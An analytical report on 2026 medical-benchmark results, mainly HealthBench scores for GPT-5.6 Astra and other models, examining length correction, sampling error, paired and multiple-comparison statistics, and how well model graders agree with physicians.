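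Changed settings could also explain much of the fall. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.6 on Hard in NAVER's run and 31.1 in OpenAI's. That 7.5-point difference is more than half the gap between GPT-5 and Astra, and length can't explain it because Sol's answers were about equally long in both runs. NAVER turned the model's reasoning off, and it may have used a different grader or version of Sol. OpenAI may also have moved to a stricter grader than the GPT-4.1 it used in 2025, which would have lowered scores for the same answers.

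The noise ceiling that OpenAI gives as a reason to move on from HealthBench does not explain the decline well. A ceiling would stop scores from rising, but it would not make them drop by ten points. It may help explain why Astra gained only 1.3 points over Sol.

Adjusted HealthBench scores have risen with each release in 2026, from 54.0 for GPT-5.4 to 56.5 for GPT-5.5, 57.0 for Sol and 58.3 for Astra. The first two scores are based on a personal blog's summary (bayesiansapien, 2026) of OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), published in April. GPT-5.5 has the same score in the Astra card, so OpenAI either kept the test fixed or reused the old result.

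Nobody outside OpenAI can extend this series back to GPT-5, because the published numbers don't include the length of the 2025 answers or the scores today's grader would give them. OpenAI could settle this by regrading its old answers, if it kept them. Until then, a real decline remains possible. If OpenAI trained its newer models to be brief, they may now omit some things that physicians wanted to see.

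### Arguments for and against the correction

OpenAI corrects for length because longer answers score higher even when the extra text is of little use, and unnecessarily long answers can be less useful to patients and clinicians. It accepts that a longer answer is sometimes better because it includes valuable information. Without the correction, a developer could raise its score by making its model wordier, without making it safer or more useful. KMed-31B shows that this risk is real, though NAVER doesn't appear to have set out to exploit it. Others, including Anthropic, NAVER and *InclusionMed*, now use the correction too.

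The penalty is also small enough that adding useful content normally raises the score. On Professional, a sentence of 100 characters lowers the score by 0.3 points, but if it meets a criterion worth 1 point in a rubric with 18 positive points, it raises it by 5.6. The scoring therefore favors keeping that sentence and cutting a paragraph that meets no criteria.

But the rubric doesn't list everything useful. Advice to unlock the front door for the ambulance crew could matter a great deal to a man with chest pain, but if no physician included it in the rubric, the formula treats it the same as padding. The target of 2,000 characters is also the same for every task, although HealthBench Professional includes both quick questions about a patient's care and requests to draft documents. A complete discharge letter may need 4,000 characters, while an answer about whether two drugs interact may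 need 200.

The correction also assumes that every extra 500 characters has the same effect, but results in *MDIA* (2026) suggest otherwise. The paper describes a medical assistant that passes each question through several language models, and reports its scores on Professional by answer length. Answers under 2,000 characters averaged 47, those between 2,000 and 3,000 averaged 68, and those between 4,000 and 5,000 averaged 71. The first increase in length came with a gain of 21 points, while roughly 2,000 more characters came with a gain of only 3. Each average covers different questions, and some of the shortest answers may have been failures, so the scores don't prove that length caused the difference. Still, one would expect diminishing returns, because a good answer usually covers the most important points first.

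If returns do diminish, the formula underestimates how a model that writes very long answers would score if it wrote less. Opus 5 loses 13.6 points for 4,600 extra characters. Much of that text may have added little to the raw score, in which case removing it would lower that score by less than 13.6 points, and a concise Opus 5 would score above 59.8. One could defend the full penalty as a way to account for readers' time, but then its size should depend on how much readers mind long answers. According to other researchers who borrowed OpenAI's method, its figure instead comes from how scores change when models write at different lengths.

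*MDIA*'s developers also tuned their system to the correction by telling it to aim for 2,000 to 3,000 characters and to cut wordiness without cutting clinical content. The average answer shrank from 4,383 to 2,789 characters, and the adjusted score rose from 61.7 to 62.7. Reversing the correction shows that the raw score fell from about 68.7 to 65.0, so the shorter answers met fewer of the physicians' criteria despite the instruction to keep clinical content. The one-point gain is well within the test's sampling error, but the result shows how a developer can trade content for a better adjusted score.

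The formula gives very short answers a bonus they may not deserve. Taken literally, it awards 5.9 points on Professional and 15.7 on Hard to a blank reply that meets no criteria. By comparison, OpenAI's o1 model earned only 7.9 raw points on Hard in 2025. The bonuses in the Astra card are much smaller (at most 2.4 points, for Astra itself on Hard), so this flaw hardly affects the comparison with Sol. It would matter more for a model that refused many questions in a single line.

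Another weakness is that the same penalty applies to every model. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, gave DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max the same Chinese-language cases three times, asking for a concise, an ordinary and a detailed interpretation. Longer answers scored higher for both models, but by different amounts. On cases that stated the clinical question outright, DeepSeek gained 4.0 points per 500 extra characters and Qwen gained 2.1. On cases built from real laboratory reports, DeepSeek gained 2.6 and Qwen gained 2.9.

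A Chinese character carries more information than an English letter, so these figures can't replace OpenAI's. But the difference between models does carry over, with one gaining almost twice as much from length as another on the same cases. If Opus 5 gained only half as much from length as OpenAI's formula assumes, its adjusted score on Professional would be 66.6 instead of 59.8.

Even so, when Zhao and colleagues applied the average penalty to ten models, the ranking on the laboratory cases stayed the same, and only a few places changed on the other cases. They treat the adjusted scores as a check on their results and caution that a penalty estimated from two models doesn't remove the influence of length. It makes sense to treat OpenAI's adjusted scores the same way. Astra leads Sol with or without the correction, but Sol's lead over GPT-5.5 on HealthBench depends on it.

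Zhao and colleagues also fixed part of the problem with short answers by giving a zero to any answer that contains a safety-critical error, however short it is. *MedRealMM* (2026), a benchmark built from online consultations in China, sets a length limit for each case in its rubric instead of using a single formula. This takes more work, but it allows longer answers for complicated cases.

There is little direct evidence about what answer length people want. *MedRealMM* set its limits because JD Health, which runs the consultations, strictly caps the length of each physician's message to keep replies concise. That cap reflects what one company thinks works for its patients, who read on a consultation platform and can ask follow-up questions. Anthropic found that Opus 5's replies were longer and more detailed than desirable in some conversations about harm reduction, but this is also the developer's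 judgement rather than the readers'. The health sections of the Astra and Opus 5 cards report no test of whether patients or clinicians prefer shorter answers. A direct test would give them long and short versions of the same advice and measure which one they understood and acted on correctly.

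## Checking whether a gain is larger than sampling error

Astra's 4.2-point lead over GPT-5.6 Sol on HealthBench Professional was measured on 525 conversations. If OpenAI had collected a different 525 of the same kind, both models' scores and the gap between them would have been slightly different. This variation is called sampling error. The health table in the Astra card has no error bars, but a reader can roughly estimate the sampling error with simple arithmetic and one number from another source.

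*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) adapts the standard methods to tests of language models. Miller, a researcher at Anthropic, treats the questions in a test as a random sample from an imaginary, unlimited supply of similar questions. The reported score then estimates the score the model would get on the whole supply, and the standard error is the typical size of the gap between the two.

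### From one score to a difference

For an average over n conversations:

standard error = spread ÷ √n

The spread is the standard deviation of the scores for single conversations, or roughly how far a typical one lies from the average. OpenAI doesn't publish it for Astra. Flathers, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *HealthBench-Psych*, provide a substitute. They picked out 610 HealthBench conversations about mental health and ran 20 models on them. GPT-5.5 scored 62.4, with a 95% interval from 60.5 to 64.3. Such an interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score, so one can work backwards:

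standard error = (64.3 − 60.5) ÷ 2 ÷ 1.96 = 0.97 points

spread = 0.97 × √610 = 24 points

With the same spread, a score on 525 conversations has a standard error of 24 ÷ √525, or 1.05 points. A gap between two models is less certain than either score because both scores contain error:

standard error of a difference = √(standard error of A² + standard error of B²)

When two scores have equal standard errors, the standard error of their difference is 1.41 times that of one score, or about 1.5 points for Professional. The table shows the same calculation for the other two sets on which Astra gained.

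| Set | Conversations | Astra's gain over Sol | Standard error of the gain | Gain ÷ standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Professional | 525 | 4.2 | 1.5 | 2.8 | 1.3 to 7.1 |
| HealthBench Hard | 1,000 | 3.5 | 1.1 | 3.3 | 1.4 to 5.6 |
| HealthBench | 5,000 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 2.7 | 0.4 to 2.2 |

A gain is conventionally considered statistically significant if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. If two models were equally good, a gap that large would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. All three gains are significant by this test. The smallest is significant only because HealthBench is large; a 1.3-point gain on Professional would be less than one standard error. After the length correction, Sol's 0.5-point lead over GPT-5.5 on HealthBench is about one standard error, so it is not significant.

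These figures are only illustrative, because the spread of 24 points comes from a different set of questions, with different graders and no correction for length. That spread is probably about right for HealthBench Hard, since 119 of the 610 mental-health conversations also belong to Hard, and GPT-5.5's interval on those implies a spread of 26 points.

That spread is probably too low for Professional. *Are We Grading Properly?* (Dixit and Hosseini, 2026) counts 1,135 criteria in the 525 conversations, or about two each, compared with nearly ten in HealthBench. With so few criteria, individual scores are often extreme. If every conversation had a single criterion, each score would be 0 or 100, and an average of 65 would mean a spread of 48. With two equally weighted criteria, met independently, the spread would be 34. Astra's gain barely passes the test with a spread of 34, which gives a standard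 error of 2.1 points, and fails with a spread of 48, which gives 3.0 points.

### Repeated answers

That calculation assumes one answer per conversation, whereas OpenAI averages eight on Professional. Averaging helps, though less than one might hope. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates two kinds of noise:

total variance = data variance + prediction variance

Variance is the square of the spread. Prediction variance arises because a model answers the same question differently each time, and averaging eight answers cuts it to an eighth. Data variance arises because some questions are harder than others, and repeating the questions doesn't reduce it. In an example from Miller, with right-or-wrong questions of evenly spread difficulty, averaging eight answers per question reduces the total variance to 42% of what it is with one answer, and unlimited answers would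 reduce it only to 33%.

Counting repeated answers as separate samples makes the standard error too small. Eight answers to each of 525 conversations make 4,200 grades, and using 4,200 as the sample size would give a standard error of 0.37 points instead of 1.05. The smaller figure is wrong because eight answers about the same patient don't provide as much information as answers about eight different patients. Miller recommends averaging the answers to each question first, then calculating the standard error across questions. He also warns against treating related questions, such as several about one passage of text, as independent. On one reading test, accounting for these groups of questions tripled the standard error.

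Whether data variance matters depends on the claim. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. ExecutiveGov explains benchmark accuracy as performance on a fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy as an estimate for the wider population of similar questions. Someone who only wants to know whether Astra did better on these 525 conversations can ignore the role of chance in which ones OpenAI collected, but a hospital choosing a model can't, because its clinicians will ask other questions.

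### Pairing the two models

The table above treats Astra and Sol as if they had sat different exams. In fact they answered the same conversations, and a difficult one tends to lower both scores. Suppose model A scores 30, 60 and 90 on three conversations and model B scores 34, 63 and 95. Each model's scores vary enormously, but B's lead is always between 3 and 5 points. A paired comparison subtracts one score from the other within each conversation and then finds the standard error of those differences. Miller gives an equivalent formula, in which r is the correlation between the two models' scores:

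paired standard error = √(A² + B² − 2 × r × A × B)

A and B are the two models' standard errors. The more the models' low scores fall on the same conversations, the closer r is to 1 and the smaller the result.

In the comparison by Flathers and colleagues, Sol scored 1.4 points below GPT-5.5. Calculated from the two models' separate intervals, the standard error of that gap would be 1.4 points, and its interval would run from −4.2 to +1.4, which includes zero. The paired interval, which uses the difference between the models' scores on each conversation, runs from −2.6 to −0.2 and excludes zero. Pairing reduced the standard error to 0.6 points. Without pairing, the same reduction would have taken about five times as many conversations.

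Those numbers imply a correlation of about 0.8. For Sol and Claude Opus 5 it is about 0.6, so pairing helped less. This may be because models from the same laboratory are trained in similar ways and tend to score poorly on the same questions, though two pairs are weak evidence for a general rule.

If Astra's scores resemble Sol's as closely as Sol's resemble GPT-5.5's, the standard errors of Astra's gains fall to roughly 0.6 points on Professional, 0.5 on Hard and 0.2 on HealthBench. Each gain is then more than six standard errors from zero. Even with the pessimistic spread of 48 on Professional, the 4.2-point gain would be about 3.3 standard errors from zero. Sampling error is therefore unlikely to explain Astra's lead. OpenAI has the score for every conversation, so it could replace this estimate with the actual paired interval in one line of the card.

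The same arithmetic gives the smallest gain a test can reliably detect. A real difference must be about 2.8 standard errors to have an 80% chance of being detected at the usual 5% threshold. On Professional, with the borrowed spread of 24, that means 4.1 points without pairing and 1.8 with it. Miller calculates that a typical paired test needs about 1,000 questions to detect a 3-point difference, and advises designers of new tests to include at least that many. Wang found a larger benefit from combining pairing with averaging on HumanEval, a coding test with 164 questions. A difference there had to reach 11 points to be significant with neither method, but only 2 to 4 points with both.

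### Twenty models on mental-health questions

Flathers and colleagues at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston built HealthBench-Psych because HealthBench doesn't label conversations by medical specialty. Claude Opus 4.8 sorted all 5,000 conversations by relevance to mental health. Three clinicians then reviewed the conversations it had selected or marked as borderline, mixed with 150 it had rejected, without seeing its labels. They voted to include 9 of the 150 (6%), which exceeded the 5% limit the team had set for missed conversations. The team then searched the rejected conversations again and found 14 more to include.

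Each model answered every conversation once, and its score is the average from three graders made by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. To check its software, the team reran GPT-4.1 on HealthBench Hard and got 15.7, compared with OpenAI's published score of 16.

| Model | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 62.7 | 60.6 to 64.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 62.4 | 60.5 to 64.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 62.0 | 59.8 to 64.1 |
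| Grok 4.5 | 61.2 | 58.9 to 63.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.0 | 58.9 to 62.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 59.1 | 56.9 to 61.3 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 57.8 | 55.5 to 60.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 56.8 | 54.5 to 59.1 |

The remaining twelve models scored between 55.4 and 17.6, with GPT-3.5 Turbo last. Flathers and colleagues describe the top five as statistically tied, meaning the test can't rank them, though they may still differ in quality. First place also depends on how one counts refusals. Opus 5 refused ten conversations, and without those it would have scored 63.1, more than Kimi K2.6.

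Two models can differ by more than sampling error even when their intervals overlap. The intervals for Opus 5 and Fable 5 overlap between 59.8 and 61.3, but in the paired comparison Fable 5 scores 2.9 points lower, with an interval from −4.5 to −1.3, which excludes zero.

Comparing five leading models means testing ten pairs, which raises the chance of a false positive. If all five models were equally good and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the 5% threshold would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The real tests share models, so the exact figure would differ. Two of the ten intervals excluded zero, those for the leads of Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.5 over Sol.

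Flathers and colleagues then applied the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which works on p-values. A p-value is the chance of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the two models were equal. With ten tests, the smallest p-value has to be below 0.05 ÷ 10 = 0.005, the next below 0.05 ÷ 9, and so on until one misses its threshold. The interval for GPT-5.5 over Sol implies a p-value of about 0.02, far above 0.005, so neither difference remained statistically significant.

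The correction is needed because a reader who looks through a ranking for interesting gaps is in effect testing all of them. The same 1.4-point gap would have counted as significant if the team had planned to test only that pair. The correction matters less for Astra's gains. The Astra card compares it with Sol on four sets, so the smallest p-value would have to be below 0.0125. The unpaired estimates above give roughly 0.001, 0.005 and 0.007 for the three gains, so all three would remain significant.

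### Did newer models get worse?

Flathers and colleagues report that the newest model in each of three families scored below its immediate predecessor. Sol was 1.4 points below GPT-5.5, Kimi K3 was 5.9 below Kimi K2.6, and Fable 5 was 2.9 below Opus 5. They conclude that progress on general benchmarks doesn't automatically improve conversations about mental health.

The two Claude models are in the wrong order, because Opus 5 is the newer one. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) covered the release of Fable 5 on June 9, and the Opus 5 system card is dated July 24. In that card, Anthropic compares Opus 5 with Fable 5 and describes Opus 5 as an upgrade to Opus 4.8. So the newer model scored higher, and neither replaced the other.

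The OpenAI pair is in the right order, but the decline is small and isn't statistically significant after correction for ten tests. It may also reflect answer length, because HealthBench-Psych scores aren't adjusted for length. If Sol's answers were 549 characters shorter than GPT-5.5's, as on the full HealthBench, OpenAI's length correction would move Sol from 1.4 points behind GPT-5.5 to 1.9 points ahead.

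The interval for Kimi K3's deficit runs from −7.7 to −4.1, so chance is a very poor explanation, although length could have contributed here too. Kimi is the only one of the three families with a clear decline, which is worth investigating but doesn't support a general claim about frontier models.

### Significant gains that may not matter

If a test has enough questions, even a trivial difference can be statistically significant. Converting points into criteria helps to show how large a gain is in practice. If all 1,135 criteria in HealthBench Professional carried equal, positive points, one point would equal about 11 more criteria met. Astra's 4.2-point gain would then be about 48 criteria, or one more in every eleven conversations. On the full HealthBench, the 1.3-point gain works out at one more criterion in every eight conversations. If the rubrics on Hard are of average length, the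 3.5-point gain there is about one more criterion in every three conversations, which is the largest of the three gains by this measure.

The importance of meeting one more criterion in eleven conversations depends on the criterion, which could be advising someone to call an ambulance or offering to reformat a letter. The Astra card gives only totals, so readers can't tell which it was.

Models with nearly equal average scores can differ greatly in safety. *WHBench* (2026), a test of answers about women's health, scored Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 67.1 and GPT-5.4 at 66.8, with almost identical uncertainty intervals. But 27.0% of Sonnet's answers contained unsafe advice or left out something necessary for safety, compared with 47.5% of GPT-5.4's.

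*InclusionMed* dropped the full HealthBench for a related reason and kept Professional. The collaboration ran eight models on the full set and judged their scores too close together to be useful. With 5,000 conversations, HealthBench is the most precise of the sets, but that precision is little help in choosing between models that score almost the same.

### Errors outside the interval

A 95% interval covers only the kinds of variation included in its calculation. It does not account for mistakes such as running the wrong model or using the wrong settings. OpenAI's September correction of a misconfiguration probably moved Astra's score on Professional by 1.3 points, about twice the paired standard error estimated above. An interval around the original score would not have revealed the mistake. An interval around the best score from several effort levels is also centred too high.

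Differences between laboratories can be even larger. After the length correction, NAVER's score for Sol on HealthBench Hard is 8.1 points higher than OpenAI's. Both used the same 1,000 conversations, so the choice of conversations can't explain the difference.

Scores also depend on how the criteria are worded. Some criteria in HealthBench Professional give full points for doing "at least one of the following", while others require everything on a list. Dixit and Hosseini split such criteria into separate items, divided the points equally among them and had each grader mark the same answers again. The scores of six models fell by 1.7 to 2.9 points with one grader and by 0.6 to 2.2 with another. The ranking stayed the same, and none of the 15 gaps between pairs of models changed significantly. This supports relying more on differences between scores in the same table than on the scores themselves,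 at least for this kind of flaw.

The choice of grader is probably the largest source of error that the usual standard errors leave out. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) counted both this choice and the wording of the grader's instructions as sources of error. In its tests on safety and political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than the corrected ones. Adding questions made the problem worse, because the confidence interval shrank while the grader's bias stayed the same.

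That multiplier doesn't carry over directly to Astra's gain. When the same grader scores both models, general harshness lowers both scores and mostly cancels out in the difference. But any bias toward Astra's writing style would remain in a paired comparison and look like a real gain, however many conversations OpenAI used.

### The worst of several attempts

A patient gets one answer, which may be much worse than the model's average. Suppose two models each answer the chest-pain question four times and average 60. One scores 60 every time and never gives dangerous advice. The other scores 80 three times and 0 once, when it dangerously recommends aspirin despite the allergy.

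A worst-of-k score distinguishes the two models. It is the average of the lowest scores in every possible group of k answers to a question. For k = 2, the first model still gets 60. The second has six possible pairs of answers, and three of them include the bad one, so it gets 40. For k = 4, the only possible group includes the bad answer, so the second model gets 0.

*A Novel Evaluation Benchmark for Medical LLMs* (2025) applied this measure to 60 medical cases with ten answers each. At k = 10, the score of MedGPT, a specialised medical model, fell by about a third, and the scores of Gemini 2.5 and Qwen3-235B fell by two thirds. These models are more than a year old, so the figures are a poor guide to current models, but they show that an average score can hide large differences between a model's answers to the same case.

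Newer models' scores on individual questions still vary from run to run. *ClinSeekAgent* (2026) ran GPT-5.6 Sol five times on two sets of clinical questions. Roughly 15% to 30% of the questions, depending on the set and the method, did not get the same score in all five runs. Gains on some questions cancelled losses on others, so the standard deviation of the overall score across runs was at most 0.4 points.

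On other tests, even the average can change from run to run. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) measured how well models back up clinical claims with exact quotations. On one of its measures, GPT-5.4 mini scored 60.3, 68.8 and 66.7 in three successive runs with identical settings.

For tasks with a right answer, *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026) reports the share of cases that a model gets right on every attempt. A model that is right 90% of the time, with its errors scattered at random, would get only 43% of cases right eight times in a row. If it always failed on the same 10% of cases, the figure would be 90%. Because a model can repeat the same mistake every time, the benchmark also tracks how often all attempts agree and how many of those verdicts are wrong.

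OpenAI applies similar reasoning in the Astra card's test of repeated jailbreak attempts, where a model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any attempt. The health section has no equivalent, although the eight answers to each conversation on Professional would be enough to calculate a worst-of-eight score without running the model again. That score would need careful interpretation, because the lowest of the eight marks may result from a bad answer or from a grading error on a good one.

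## Checking a grader against physicians

Researchers estimate how often a grader makes mistakes by having physicians mark a sample of replies against the same criteria and comparing the two sets of verdicts. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 healthcare studies that used a language model as a judge. Among those that checked the judge against people, agreement was often moderate to strong but varied widely by task. The studies also measured agreement in many ways, some of which can make a useless grader look good.

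### Accuracy, macro F1 and kappa

Suppose a physician marks 100 criteria and finds 77 met and 23 not met, the same proportions as in HealthBench's physician data. Grader A marks ten of the met criteria as not met and ten of the unmet criteria as met. Grader B marks every criterion as met without reading the replies.

| | Says "met" when the physician says "met" (77) | Says "met" when the physician says "not met" (23) | Accuracy | Macro F1 | Cohen's kappa |
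|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grader A | 67 | 10 | 80% | 0.72 | 0.44 |
| Grader B | 77 | 23 | 77% | 0.44 | 0 |

Accuracy is the share of a grader's verdicts that match the physicians'. The two graders' accuracy differs by only three percentage points, although Grader B would never detect that a reply had left something out.

Macro F1 separates them by giving both verdicts equal weight. For each verdict:

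F1 = 2 × both ÷ (2 × both + only one)

"Both" is how often the grader and the physician both gave that verdict, and "only one" is how often just one did. For "met", Grader B scores 2 × 77 ÷ (2 × 77 + 23) = 0.87. For "not met", it scores 0 because it never gives that verdict. Its macro F1 is the average of the two scores, 0.44.

Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that would occur by chance:

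kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Two markers who each said "met" at random 77% of the time would agree in 0.77 × 0.77 + 0.23 × 0.23 = 64.6% of cases. Kappa adjusts for this chance agreement, with 0 meaning no better than chance and 1 meaning perfect agreement. Grader A's kappa is (0.80 − 0.646) ÷ (1 − 0.646) = 0.44.

Kappa can be low despite high agreement when one verdict is rare. For *JHealthBench-L*, Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026) adapted part of HealthBench for Japan and had pairs of physicians review the wording of 1,020 criteria. The physicians agreed on 93.7% of them, nearly always that there was no problem, yet kappa was close to zero. At least one physician objected to each of 65 criteria, but the two in a pair almost never objected to the same one.

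For numerical scores, such as marks from 1 to 10, researchers often use the intraclass correlation (ICC):

ICC = variance between replies ÷ (variance between replies + variance between markers of the same reply)

The ICC is 1 when all markers agree on each reply's score, and 0.5 when markers differ about a single reply as much as replies differ from each other.

### The HealthBench physician verdicts

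The largest published check on a health grader uses the 60,896 physician verdicts that OpenAI released with HealthBench. According to Borgohain and Mariathas, the verdicts come from 186 physicians and cover 29,511 cases, each pairing one reply with one criterion. Physicians marked the criterion as met 77.0% of the time and disagreed with each other in 22.5% of cases.

GPT-4.1, OpenAI's original grader, had a macro F1 of 0.709 on this data, slightly below Grader A in the example. If its errors were split evenly between false "met" and false "not met" grades, it graded about 45% of the criteria that physicians marked as not met as "met".

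Physicians agreed with each other about as poorly. They gave a "met" verdict 77% of the time, and two physicians marking at random at that rate would disagree in 35.4% of cases. They actually disagreed in 22.5%, which gives a kappa of about 0.36. *MeditronFO* (Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues, 2026) compared each physician's verdicts with those of the others who had marked the same case and found a macro F1 of 0.672. Gemma-4-31B, a Google model that anyone can download, matched physicians slightly better than they matched each other, with a score of 0.698 (95% interval 0.692 to 0.705).

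This doesn't mean that Gemma judges replies better than a physician. Suppose most physicians would share a view on each case, but any one physician departs from it at random 13% of the time. Two physicians would then disagree in about 22.5% of cases, because either could depart from the shared view. A grader that always gave the shared view would disagree with a physician in only 13% of cases, and its macro F1 would be about 0.78. This figure is rough, because real physicians depart from the shared view more often on some cases than others, but it suggests that GPT-4.1 and Gemma perform at about the level of one physician and that a better grader could score noticeably higher.

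### Newer validations

Hisada and colleagues adapted 79 HealthBench conversations to Japanese healthcare, replacing foreign emergency numbers, drugs and guidelines. Two physicians marked one model reply for most of these conversations, and the team settled the physicians' disagreements to produce an answer key of 997 verdicts. Nine grader configurations scored between 0.795 and 0.851 against the key, while the physicians scored 0.756 against each other.

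All nine graders scored higher than the physicians, but the scores aren't directly comparable. The team scored the graders against a key from which it had removed much of the individual variation, but scored the physicians against each other. Against the same key, the two sets of physician verdicts scored 0.858 and 0.898, higher than any grader. That comparison favors the physicians because their own verdicts went into the key. A fair test would need a third group of physicians who had no part in writing it.

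The best grader in the Japanese study was Qwen3.8-27B, a model small enough to run on one graphics card. With its reasoning turned off it scored 0.851, level with Claude Opus 5.5 (0.850), and with reasoning on it scored lower (0.820 and 0.825). GPT-6.1 Sol came last. So a laboratory can't assume that its strongest model, or the most reasoning, will grade most accurately.

*LiveMedBench* (Yan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) found that physicians agreed with each other more than a model grader agreed with them. The test uses cases from online medical communities, and a language model turns the advice physicians gave there into criteria. Two physicians marked replies to 50 cases using 292 criteria. GPT-4.1 had a macro F1 of 0.76 against the two physicians, compared with 0.89 between them. The criteria mostly concern accuracy and completeness, which may be easier for two physicians to agree on than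 HealthBench's standard criteria about appropriate behaviour.

Yan and colleagues used the same 50 cases to test whether grading by criteria or by one overall mark agreed better with the physicians' scores. The correlation with those scores was 0.54 for criteria and 0.26 for the overall mark, where 1 would mean that the scores rose and fell exactly together. The overall marks also tended to be too generous to poor replies. These results support OpenAI's choice of criteria only weakly, because with 50 cases the 95% intervals overlap (about 0.31 to 0.71 for criteria and −0.02 to 0.50 for the overall mark). The comparison also probably favoured grading by criteria, because the physicians marked the replies that way.

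Another approach is to combine several graders. Borgohain and Mariathas cite MedHELM, a large collection of medical tests by Bedi and colleagues, in which a jury of language models had an ICC of 0.47, compared with 0.43 between clinicians. They suspect that the jury was more consistent than the clinicians, not better at judging answers. That seems plausible, since averaging several opinions removes some of the random variation in each, and it would help a panel of clinicians too. Both ICCs are below 0.5, which researchers usually call poor.

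| Validation | Physician data | Measure | Graders | Physicians with each other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 on HealthBench | 29,511 cases | Macro F1 | 0.709 | 0.672 |
| Gemma-4-31B on HealthBench | 29,511 cases | Macro F1 | 0.698 | 0.672 |
| Nine configurations on JHealthBench-L | 997 settled verdicts | Macro F1 | 0.795 to 0.851 | 0.756 |
| GPT-4.1 on LiveMedBench | 292 criteria | Macro F1 | 0.76 | 0.89 |
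| Jury of models on MedHELM | Clinicians' scores | ICC | 0.47 | 0.43 |

The rows are hard to compare because macro F1 depends on how common each verdict is and on whether the graders are scored against individual physicians or a settled key. Qwen's 0.851 in Japan therefore doesn't mean it is a better grader than GPT-4.1 was on HealthBench.

### Why physicians disagree

If a few harsh physicians caused most of the disagreement, a benchmark could drop them or adjust their verdicts. To test whether they did, Borgohain and Mariathas scored each verdict as 1 for "met" or 0 for "not met" and split the variance into three parts.

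| Part | Share of variance | What it reflects |
|---|---|---|
| Physician | 2.4% | Some physicians are more lenient than others |
| Criterion | 15.8% | Replies meet some criteria more often than others |
| Remainder | 81.8% | Everything else about the case, including chance |

Borgohain and Mariathas attribute the remaining 81.8% to the individual case, but it also includes differences in quality between replies, because their calculation has no separate term for these. If two physicians agree that one reply meets a criterion and another doesn't, that difference is counted in the remainder even though the physicians don't disagree. Going by the disagreement rate, roughly 60 of the 81.8 percentage points come from physicians disagreeing about the same reply for reasons other than general leniency, and about 20 come from real differences between replies.

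Physicians' general leniency has very little effect on how often they disagree. Seven physicians had unusual marking habits, but leaving out their verdicts reduced the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points. Disagreement also didn't differ significantly between any two medical specialties. It varied somewhat with the subject of the criterion, from 19.2% for expressing uncertainty to 30.0% for seeking more context, with emergency referrals at 25.8%. Borgohain and Mariathas also tried to predict disagreement from the text of the conversation, reply and criterion, but did little better than chance.

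Missing information had a clearer effect. In a separate exercise, physicians had labelled some HealthBench conversations by whether they involved uncertainty and whether more information could resolve it.

| Type of conversation | Cases | Physicians disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| True medical uncertainty only | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 3,420 | 28.0% |

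The odds of physicians disagreeing (the chance that they disagree divided by the chance that they agree) were 0.28 ÷ 0.72 = 0.39 when something was missing and 0.132 ÷ 0.868 = 0.15 when there was no uncertainty, a ratio of 2.55. For true medical uncertainty, the ratio was 1.01 (95% interval 0.82 to 1.25), so there was no detectable effect, although a modest one remains possible.

Physicians can agree on how to judge a reply even when medicine has no settled answer, because they may all think a good reply should explain that the evidence is mixed. They may disagree when the question leaves out context. Suppose someone writes that her mother's blood pressure is 170 and asks whether the mother should take another tablet, without naming the drug. One physician may accept cautious general advice, while another may insist that the model ask about the drug first.

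Filling in the missing details would probably make the verdicts more consistent, but it would also make the test less realistic, because patients often leave things out and a good chatbot has to detect that. The possible gain in consistency is also limited, because these labels explain only 3.4% of the variation in disagreement.

Much of the remaining disagreement may be chance. No physician marked the same case twice, so the data can't show how often physicians would disagree with themselves. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who examined the same borderline breast biopsies twice gave the same diagnosis only 53% of the time. If HealthBench's physicians were nearly as inconsistent, no change to the criteria would remove most of the disagreement.

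### From agreement to reliability

If a grader agrees with physicians about as well as they agree with each other on HealthBench, that is weaker evidence than it seems that the grader can replace them. This is partly because 94.1% of the cases were marked by exactly two physicians. When those two disagree, any verdict the grader gives matches one and contradicts the other. A coin toss would do equally well on these cases, so they can't be used to measure the grader's quality.

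The cases on which both physicians agree are more informative. If GPT-4.1's mistakes were equally common in both directions, its macro F1 implies that it contradicted both physicians in about 12% of those cases. Both physicians can be wrong, but that rate on the clearer cases is more worrying than "as good as a physician" suggests. Publishing this figure for each grader would take little work, because the physicians' verdicts are already available.

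Agreement with physicians also doesn't make a grader's verdict correct. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues had Gemma choose the safer of two answers and compared its choices with those of clinicians. Gemma agreed with the clinicians as well as they agreed with each other, with a kappa of 0.31 in both cases. That meets the usual standard, but the clinicians agreed only weakly on which answer was safer. In a small audit of training data, Gemma was also one of two models that found only three of six factual errors.

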